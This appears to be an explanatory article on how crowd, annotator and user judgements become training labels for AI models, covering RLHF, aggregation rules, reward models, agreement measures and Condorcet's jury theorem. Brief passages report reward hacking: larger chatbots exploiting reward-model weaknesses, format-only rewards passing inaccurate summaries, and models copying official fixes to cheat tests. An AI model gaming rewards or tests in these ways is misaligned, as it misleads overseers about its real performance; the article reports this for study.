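# Using crowd or user opinion as ground truth for training AI models

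## How people's opinions become training labels

Using crowd or user opinion as ground truth means treating the combined judgements of many people as the standard that an AI model should meet. In machine learning, ground truth is the set of reference answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Some reference answers, like the result of a long multiplication, don't depend on anyone's opinion. But for much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as giving advice or drafting a wedding speech, developers have little besides people's opinions to use as a reference. They count users' clicks, collect existing signs of popularity, or pay workers to judge outputs, and then train on the results.

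Most of the discussion concerns large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across huge collections of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that after this first stage, a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its source texts, including harmful and biased ones. Developers then use people's judgements to try to turn the model into a usable assistant.

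### From two answers to one label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is always good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

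That preference is a label, meaning a recorded judgement about one item. The person may have cared about the correct name, liked the caveat, or taken the longer reply as a sign of effort, but the recorded choice is the same in each case.

One person can also be careless or eccentric, so developers often collect several judgements and combine them using a rule, which is called aggregation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA gathered judgements on more than 40,000 pairs of answers, with three to five annotators (people who give labels, usually for pay) on each pair. Each annotator picked a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option of zero. Annotators could also declare neither answer valid, and the researchers removed a pair if even one annotator did so.

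Suppose five annotators had scored the president answers this way, with Ramaphosa second, and gave +3, +3, +2, +1 and −2. NVIDIA's rule keeps the three scores that agree most (3, 3 and 2), averages them to 2.67 and rounds to 3, "much better". A plain average of all five would be 1.4, which rounds to 1, "slightly better", so the strength of the label depends on an averaging rule that the annotators didn't choose.

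The rule also discards pairs on which even the three closest scores differ by more than 2. If three annotators give −1, +1 and +1, the average rounds to 0, which counts as a tie. Later training leaves out ties, including this one, even though two of the three annotators preferred the second answer. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among their annotators, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They credit this partly to the filtering, so the figure describes agreement in the judgements left after filtering, not people's initial agreement.

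### Who gives the opinions, and what goes unrecorded

**Paid annotators** often judge one output at a time, for example by marking whether a reply is harmful or rating its helpfulness from 1 to 5. They usually work through a data vendor and follow written guidelines. The HelpSteer3 project recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. It instructed them to mark down answers in the wrong language and to look for adequate comments in code. They could search the web but could not use a language model. A label collected this way reflects both the annotator's opinion and the client's instructions, and the two can't be separated using the score alone. The HelpSteer3 annotators also explained each choice in a sentence or two, but the averaged score omits these explanations.

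**Pairwise comparisons** ask which of two outputs is better. They have become the standard format because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Many comparisons come from paid annotators, as at NVIDIA. Others come from volunteers on LMArena, a public website where visitors put their own question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. The winner may be excellent or just the less bad of two wrong answers, and the vote looks the same in both cases unless the form offers a "neither" button.

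**User feedback** comes from people as they use a product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for using it because experts who apply a company's guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They used the heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, which users add by pressing and holding on a reply. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers labelled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0, then oversampled the replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the one million training examples. A 0 can therefore mean that the user was annoyed by the reply, liked it but didn't react, or didn't finish reading it.

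Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at least give users a way to object. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but the click does not identify what. Anthropic stores the whole conversation with the click, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody can connect a thumbs-up to the same user's complaint a week later that the advice failed.

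Users also complain in words, and researchers disagree about how useful those complaints are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results to the way researchers score the experiments. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%. But in cases where only the larger model's complaint-based revision had fixed the problem, another language model comparing its two revisions preferred that one just 34% of the time.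 The figures from real conversations are rough, since the automatic check for a fix agreed only weakly with a human's. However, seeing the complaint also helped models fix answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, where the check was much more reliable.

Complaints do contain information, but it is less clear whether they contain information about the answer. In the same study, an automatic filter judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That request is useful for the next reply to this user, but using it as a general training label would penalize a good recipe.

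**Popularity signals**, such as upvotes on forum posts and citations of papers, come from people who weren't asked to judge anything for training. Researchers convert the counts into comparisons. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to produce 720,341 labelled pairs of papers. These signals are abundant and nearly free, but the counts don't show why each person voted or cited, or how many others saw the same item and passed it by.

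### From labels to a changed model

No company can ask people about every reply a chatbot might produce. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne describes in four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. Second, a rule combines their rankings. Third, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. Fourth, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

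The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it produces a single number for an answer instead of the next word. To get such numbers from comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of winning. If A wins 80% of the comparisons, its odds are 4 to 1, and the gap between the scores must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Training reaches that gap in small steps. Each comparison raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability the reward model had given to the opposite result. At a gap of 1.39, each win for A widens the gap by 0.2 units and each win for B narrows it by 0.8. A wins four times for each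 win by B, so these changes cancel out.

Only the difference between two answers' reward scores is meaningful. Scores of 101.39 and 100 fit the data as well as 1.39 and 0, so a reward score does not measure truth, or even quality on a fixed scale. The difference is also the same whether every annotator chooses A 80% of the time or 80% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B.

In the last step, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its earlier behaviour. Without it, training tends to exploit the reward model's errors rather than improve the answers. The strength of the penalty, usually written τ, also determines how much people's preferences change the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to say Zuma or Ramaphosa, and the reward is 1.39 higher for Ramaphosa, training in the idealised solution multiplies the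 odds of Ramaphosa by exp(1.39/τ). With τ = 1, the chatbot ends up saying Ramaphosa 80% of the time, the same share as among the people. With τ = 0.5 it says Ramaphosa 94% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 almost always. Suppressing the minority's answer is helpful when that answer is factually wrong, but less clearly so when the question is a matter of taste.

Training often combines a reward model trained on preferences with other signals, each with its own weight. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness, as judged by annotators, a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. They then trained three versions of the model, with predicted hearts added at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI also combines many signals, and it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

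Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the chatbot on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected.

### Where a program can check the answer

For some tasks, developers no longer ask people for their opinions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verification function replaces the reward model and rewards the chatbot only for a verifiably correct answer. The function may compare a result with the known solution, run unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should), or send a formal proof to a proof checker. Engineers like these rewards because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned reward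 model is an approximation with gaps.

NVIDIA used both methods on one model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on about 22,000 programming problems with up to 50 unit tests each, more than 120,000 mathematics problems, and simulated banking requests where software compares the final state of a database with the correct one. The model was also trained on about 300,000 proofs and statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. NVIDIA ran a round of RLHF between two rounds of training with checkable rewards. It trained the reward model for RLHF on HelpSteer3, LMArena votes and some synthetic safety data.

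The distinction between the two methods is less clear than their names suggest. One checkable task was to summarise a document in a prescribed data format, and the reward depended only on the format, so an inaccurate summary could earn full marks. In another, a language model decided whether the chatbot had followed subtle instructions over several turns, so the reward still depended on a judgement, though not a person's. Models can also cheat on tests. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the engineers hid the tests, deleted the later history of each software project and blocked downloads from GitHub to stop the model from copying the official fix.

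Developers still use opinion as a training signal where no such test exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the preference data from Nemotron 3 Nano. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's engineers saw larger chatbots exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often, so they built a bigger reward model and kept using human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company uses crowd workers for.

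The South African answers fall on both sides of this line. A program could check the president's name, but only people can judge, if anyone can, whether the advice to consult newer sources improves the reply or pads it. A single preference covers both. When developers recruit annotators, word the instructions and pick a rule for combining the results, they have to take a position on three questions: whether the judgement is about something that can be right or wrong at all; if so, whether the label captures that thing or something that merely tends to accompany it, such as length or a friendly tone; and whose judgement counts, and for how much, when people disagree. Coyne finds that developers often leave their reasons partly or wholly unstated.

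## What it means to treat opinion as ground truth

Suppose a company asks a thousand people in one town three yes-or-no questions. Do these two drugs interact dangerously? Do you find this phrase offensive? Should our chatbot refuse to discuss drug doses with someone who won't explain why they are asking? To each question, 700 answer yes.

Whether the drugs interact doesn't depend on what the town thinks. The answers are at best evidence, and a thousand pharmacists would provide better evidence than a thousand passers-by. The question about the phrase asks for the townspeople's own opinions. If the sample is fair and people answered honestly, then most people in the town do find the phrase offensive, and a linguist who denied it would be wrong about the town. The question about doses asks people to make a decision, which depends partly on facts such as how many overdoses a refusal would prevent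 and how many worried parents it would turn away. But someone who knew all of these facts would still have to choose how much help to give up for how much safety, and the 700 votes matter only if the voters have some claim to a say in that choice.

Coyne draws similar lines, and argues that the right way to collect judgements depends mainly on what kind of standard, if any, the question has. Questions on the same topic can differ in this. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but Coyne treats whether a chatbot should state the answer or decline to discuss it as a separate question, and would put that question to the public. One could object to letting the public decide, on the grounds that a majority shouldn't be able to stop a chatbot from stating a settled fact, but that objection doesn't make the decision a factual question.

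### Two hard cases: harm and humour

"Is this reply harmful?" can be any of the three kinds of question, depending on the reply. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose will injure people whether or not anyone objects to it. A joke about a religion may do harm mainly because people take offence. Whether to explain lock-picking depends on how much risk the company should accept.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this difficulty in the development of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. The researchers first asked annotators to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph might hurt a reader but help an engineer build a toxicity filter. They replaced the label with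 narrower questions, such as whether an output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class.

A further step is to ask annotators only about facts and let software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. For each rule they took 2,000 pictures or texts. Twenty people per item, who had not seen the rule, said whether each of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three. Another twenty people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

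People who saw the rule found fewer violations in all four settings, and they were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. For meals and dogs, the average gap in violations found was between 15 and 20 percentage points. Telling the first group what the judgement was for, such as clothes for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels then flagged more violations than people did. The effect varied a lot between settings. Labels differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the online comments, which is no more than might occur by chance at a 5% significance level. Comments are the closest of the four to a chatbot's replies, so the experiment gives more reason to check for the problem than to assume it is large.

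Some questions about humour have a ground truth, even though people often disagree about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people judged 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) asked five experts to pick the funnier of two cartoon captions and scored their choices against an existing ranking. The experts matched the ranking 78% of the time when the captions ranked 10th and 1,000th, and 61.6% when they ranked 30th and 300th. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the ranking. An expert who prefers the 300th caption to the 30th has predicted the ranking incorrectly, but it would be odd to say that the expert is wrong to find that caption funnier.

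### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne describes three reasons a developer might let an annotator's judgement count. One is **extension**, in which annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The annotators should answer as the designers would, and designers who dislike an answer can overrule it.

When a judgement serves as **evidence**, it gives the designers a reason to believe something they might not already believe, so ignoring it would be irrational. The belief may be about an independent fact, as in the drug example, or about what a community thinks, as in the phrase example.

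In the **authority** role, annotators decide what the system should do. Designers have a reason to comply because of who the annotators are, even if nobody has shown that their answer is correct. Coyne doesn't think a lone crowdworker has this authority. In Coyne's view, the annotators must be a random or representative group, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", and the designers must have consented to be bound by its decisions.

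Factual questions and questions about a community's views both call for the evidence role. For the third kind, where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, Coyne allows either extension or authority. For instance, a company may choose its chatbot's tone of voice itself, since it owns the product and nobody else has much standing to complain. The case for authority gets stronger as the decision affects more people.

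Each role has consequences for how to run the project:

| Role | Whom to choose | Example of wording | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers or with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare them with each other | Usually a single verdict |
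| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Use neither agreement nor the designers' answers | The share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Use neither agreement nor the designers' answers | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

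Disagreement among annotators means different things for questions of fact and questions of opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators answer yes. If the question is whether two drugs interact, the useful output is "probably yes", and under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem a majority is more reliable than one person. Training a model to treat the drugs as 60% interacting would confuse doubt about a fact with the fact itself. If the question is whether people find a phrase offensive, the 60% is the finding, and rounding it up to "yes" discards the other 40 people's answers.

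For facts, the table could include an answer key, if the key comes from a source like a drug reference book. Coyne worries that such keys usually record what the designers think, in which case they test how well annotators extend the designers' own judgments.

Many projects never tell annotators which role they have. An instruction like "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" fits every role. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many protocols underspecify the criteria, especially when the annotators are experts, and leave the reward model to infer them from the choices. Coyne expects a mix of answers, with one annotator guessing at company policy, another reporting a personal reaction, and a third trying to judge real harm. The reward model then treats all of these as answers to the same question.

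### When agreement is a useful check

Developers often measure the quality of labels by how much annotators agree. This makes sense when the labels record a fact that doesn't depend on what annotators think. If ten pharmacists separately examine the same pair of drugs and nine report an interaction, the drugs probably interact. If the pharmacists split five to five, some of them are wrong, and the developer should look for better experts or a clearer question.

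Annotators can also agree because they share a mistake. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) had five language models choose the funniest card over 9,894 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity. The models agreed with each other substantially more than with human players, partly because they shared biases toward certain positions in the list of cards. So even for facts, checking labels by agreement works only to the extent that annotators don't share the same errors.

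Judging data quality by how often raters agree is wrong in principle when the data is meant to record a population's views. If 60% of a town finds a phrase offensive and 40% doesn't, two residents picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a perfect survey would show the same level of agreement. If a developer took this as a sign of poor quality and removed the 40 dissenters from a sample of 100, agreement would rise to 100%, but the data would wrongly show that everyone in the town finds the phrase offensive.

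In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed how much annotators' agreement depends on their instructions. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal feelings, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", given only a short definition.

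The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators who gave their personal feelings agreed 73.9% of the time. Most people gave most of the posts the same label, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and κ to 0.78.

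The posts were the same, so the guidelines produced agreement by having people apply someone else's definition of hate speech, not by revealing agreement that already existed. That is a success if a social media company wants moderators to enforce its policy, which is the extension role, but it doesn't show whether the policy is right or whether users share it. Röttger and colleagues point out that when people give their own views, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is.

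The group with the short definition had a κ of only 0.15. They also disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal feelings, so they had apparently relied on their own opinions. This supports Coyne's concern that when instructions are vague, a developer can ask what sounds like a question about a standard and get personal opinions instead.

### Two annotation policies from 2022

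Coyne applies the three roles to two papers that did much to establish RLHF. The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT is the example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues said they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. When choosing about 40 contractors, they checked how often candidates agreed with them in ranking responses and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

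The researchers also decided which values took priority when they conflicted. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Because the rule changed, an annotator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without changing their mind about either answer.

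Still, Coyne's label covers only part of the paper, whose account of whom the model is aligned to lists the annotators first and the researchers second. The annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's customers also shaped the data through the prompts they submitted. For most of the project, the company picked those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in OpenAI's networks. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. To limit costs, most comparisons went to only one contractor each, so one person's taste could decide a label where the instructions didn't settle it.

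In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. They selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, reasoning that people who write well would also judge well, and did not filter them by agreement. They later found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. OpenAI would have counted such a figure against a candidate labeler. Bai and colleagues also called it poor, but they kept the labels, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

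Coyne reads this as the evidence role, since the designers were relying on other people's judgement for information. The crowd was smaller than the word suggests, as roughly 20 workers had at one stage produced about 80% of the data. Their votes were also predictably weak evidence about facts, because Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check much. The workers often preferred replies that contained web links that didn't work, and collecting more such votes would have made the preference for fake links look better supported.

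Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept people's judgments of helpfulness but replaced crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness with those of an AI model using written principles. In Coyne's view, choosing specific principles extends the designers' preferences, while the model draws on its training text for evidence of what the words in them mean and how people apply them.

### Mixtures that contradict themselves

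Real projects often combine roles, but Coyne argues that some combinations can't work. Authority and extension are inconsistent, because a company can't let people make a decision and then remove those who decide differently from the company.

Extension and evidence usually conflict as well. If the designers think a reply is harmless and the annotator has good reason to think otherwise, the annotator can't both copy the designers and correct them. The two don't conflict when the designers want the model to be right. A team that wants accurate answers about drugs can hire pharmacists and tell them to ignore the team's own beliefs. Pharmacists who do so are carrying out the team's wishes.

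Of the roles opinion can play, evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne uses the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because the jurors were chosen at random. A panel's judgments on chatbot policy could likewise serve as both evidence and authority, although its members might sometimes have to choose between what they think is true and what the people they represent want.

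By this standard, Coyne finds minor contradictions in both 2022 projects. OpenAI screened people for agreement with its researchers, but also asked them which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, a question that is useful only if the people screened might know something the researchers don't. Anthropic relied on its workers' independent judgement but kept a Slack channel open with them, which Coyne thinks let the designers' views influence that judgement. The second charge is weaker, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

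Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate qualities and using a different process for each, with experts checking medical facts, a survey measuring offensiveness and the company choosing the tone. The Anthropic experiment offers some support for splitting. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so a single "better" label would have hidden a conflict between the two.

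But someone still has to combine the results. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and no annotator's judgement about any single reply could have shown whether those weights were right. Coyne accepts this and replies that the three roles also apply to choosing the weights. That is fair, but it means that separate processes only postpone the hardest decision.

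### Can annotators have authority at all?

Annotators did not have the final say in either of the two 2022 projects, and there are reasons to doubt that they ever could. Coyne answers three objections.

Coyne uses "authority" to mean only the ability to give others reasons that are somewhat binding whether or not the person giving them is right. This doesn't have to involve commands, so the word isn't necessarily too grand for people clicking through examples on a screen.

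Another objection is that annotators are almost always judging something, such as which reply is more helpful, and such a judgement can only be evidence of the right answer. Coyne replies that many prompts are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that answering them amounts to making a decision. If annotators are asked only which output they prefer, their answer need not be evidence of anything further. This works for a question like how formal a chatbot should be. But it also makes the wording important, because "which do you prefer?" can equally be asked about drug advice, where a preference doesn't establish which answer is correct.

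The most serious objection is that the designers set up the whole process, pay the annotators and can dismiss them. Coyne compares this to a government that creates an independent agency and then lets the agency supervise it. Delegated power can be real, as long as the designers do not interfere once the process is running.

The comparison with independent agencies shows that annotators can have authority but usually lack the safeguards that would protect it. An independent agency typically has a legal mandate, and a government that overrules it has to do so in public, whereas a company that discards inconvenient labels may leave no trace outside its own servers. Coyne concedes that companies seldom explicitly consent to be bound. Without that consent, a company that calls annotators representatives can pass off its own choices as theirs. For now, the authority role is better understood as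 a condition a developer would have to meet than as a description of ordinary annotation work.

### Training a judge on citations

Measuring a community's views is different from finding out what is good, as the work of Tong and colleagues illustrates. They used citations to train models to judge research ideas. They define "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and impact as the total number of citations a paper can be expected to receive. Under these definitions, the more cited of two papers is the better one.

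They began with 2.1 million preprints published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, because citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 75 citations would be excluded because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

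The judge is a language model that reads two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning and picks A or B. In training, it received a reward of 1 when it picked the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The prompt asks which paper "has a higher citation count" and does not mention merit. In one published example, the model's reasoning covers publication date, topic and "citation momentum" before it reaches the right answer.

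The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model becoming more consistent. The test pairs were also easier than the training pairs, because the two papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model with no such training, scored 81.6%, or 11 fewer pairs, so much of the ability to predict citations seems to come with general knowledge of a field.

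The trained judge predicts reception well. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after the training data ended. The improvement persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and the same quarter of the year, so that the author's fame could not explain the difference. Accuracy rose less for biology preprints, from 65.0% to 70.6%, so what the judge learned doesn't transfer equally well to every field.

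The judge also got better at predicting peer reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference, improving from 76.8% to 88.5%. This is the best evidence that it learned something beyond the habits of people who cite papers, since reviewers score a submission without knowing how often others will cite it. But the researchers first removed the half of the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth, which were typically 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the judge can tell papers with very high scores from those with very low scores, but not how well it does on papers that divide experts.

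All of these tests compare the judge with some form of reception, rather than with a measure of merit that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether other laboratories could reproduce the result or whether the proof was correct. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations also reflect the prestige of the journal and the author's network. The comparison of papers by the same scientist partly answers the objection about networks, but not the one about prestige, because it doesn't match papers by where they appeared.

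Gong and colleagues prefer to train on journal prestige directly. They sorted journals into four tiers and trained models to predict the tier from a short description of the research idea. In management research, their best model was right 59.2% of the time. A majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members was right 41.6% of the time on the ideas where the vote wasn't tied, and guessing would give 25%. This doesn't establish that the model judges ideas better than the editors, because the tiers came from experts' views of the journals. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy rather than "ground-truth quality". An editor who thought highly of an idea from a low-tier journal was marked wrong, even if the idea was good.

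The human raters in this study barely agreed with each other, with a κ of 0.03 to 0.05. Gong and colleagues see such disagreement as noise, which institutions average out over many decisions to leave a usable signal of quality. They may be right, but low agreement could also mean that researchers value different things, such as rigour or novelty, in which case journal rankings may record which of these preferences has won.

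Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation judge as a reward model to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three language models compared its proposals with those it made before training and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the gain. The three evaluators also had to predict which idea would attract more citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the research.

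This second step changes what the citations are used for. When the judge was predicting citation counts, those counts were the fact being predicted, so the labels were ground truth to the extent that the database was accurate. Once the judge's predictions determine which ideas a model learns to propose, citations stand in for a decision about what science should pursue. Tong and colleagues appeal to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But a citation count includes everyone who cited the paper, including those who did so to disagree, and none of them were voting on what researchers should do next.

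## When a majority is good evidence of the truth

In the earlier example, 700 of the thousand townspeople said that the two drugs interact dangerously. The strength of this evidence depends on how people reached their answers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic theorem on this subject in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that one answer is correct, that the voters decide independently, and that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct answer. Then a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

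For n voters, the probability is a sum over every possible size k of a correct majority:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. With p = 0.4, larger groups do worse, and the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% with 101. When p is just above one half, accuracy rises slowly as voters are added. At p = 0.51, the majority is right only about 58% of the time even with 101 voters.

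Adding two voters to a group can change the majority's answer only if the existing votes differ by one. Two correct voters fix the result if the correct answer was one vote behind, and two mistaken voters make it wrong if the correct answer was one vote ahead. If each voter is right with probability p, these corrections are p/(1 − p) times as common as the new errors. The ratio is 1.5 when p is 0.6, so a larger group is more likely to be right. When p is 0.4 the ratio is 2/3, so each new pair does more harm than good.

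The same ratio shows how strong the theorem's claim is. Suppose the townspeople were independent and each was right 60% of the time. If the odds started even, each of the 400 votes in the majority's lead would multiply them by 1.5, bringing the odds that the drugs interact to about 10^70 to 1. A town's vote can't justify that much confidence, so these assumptions don't describe the town.

### Testing the premises

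*Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin, 2021), a paper by the developers of a free toolkit for combining labels, notes that the most widely used methods for category labels assume one objectively correct label per task. This assumption is easy to overlook because software doesn't check it. Given votes on whether a joke is funny, these methods will still return a "true" label, and some will also estimate each person's skill at identifying that label.

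A person's competence varies from question to question. Someone who gets 90% of geography questions right may still be wrong about a particular city, and if most people are wrong about that city, asking more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When there are more than two options, though, voters don't need to be right more than half the time, as long as they choose the right answer more often than any single wrong one. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) reports that when workers sorted 700 music clips into ten genres, only 56% of the individual labels were right, but a majority vote over about four labels per clip was right 70% of the time.

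Independence is the premise that fails most often. For example, in the same collection of datasets, workers judged whether 3,000 film reviews were positive or negative. Individual labels were right 79% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a vote over five or six labels would have been right about 93% of the time, but it was right only 89% of the time. Presumably many workers misread the same reviews, such as sarcastic ones.

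A larger crowd makes it more obvious that people's errors are not independent. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,000 small photographs that 2,571 people sorted into ten classes. Each photograph received about 51 labels, and individual labels were right about 95% of the time. If errors were independent, the chance of even one wrong majority among the 10,000 photographs would be less than one in a trillion, but the majority was wrong on 78 of them. Some of those 78 may be mistakes in the reference labels, but adding more people doesn't correct a mistake that most people make, such as taking a blurred cat for a dog.

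People also make the same errors because they use the same sources. Suppose that 30% of annotators look up each question on the same website, which is right 80% of the time, and the other 70% judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. When the website is right, about 72% of annotators are right (30% + 60% × 70%). When it is wrong, only 42% are right (60% × 70%), so the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong. With 101 annotators, the majority is right about 81% of the time, and as the crowd grows, this approaches 80%, the accuracy of the website.

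Using the website raised the average annotator's accuracy from 60% to 66%, but it lowered the accuracy of a majority vote of 101 annotators from 98% to 81%. A minority of copiers is enough to cause this. If independent annotators are right 60% of the time, they can outvote the website's errors in a large crowd only when fewer than one annotator in six relies on it.

The theorem's assumptions of independence and competence are each easy to defend alone but hard to defend together. People may well judge a particular blurred photograph independently of each other, but most of them judge it wrongly, so p is below one half for that photograph. Averaged over all photographs, p is well above one half, but the errors are not independent, because people tend to get the same photographs wrong.

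### Giving better annotators more weight

Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally accurate. If they aren't, and a developer knows how accurate each one is, there is a best way to weight their votes.

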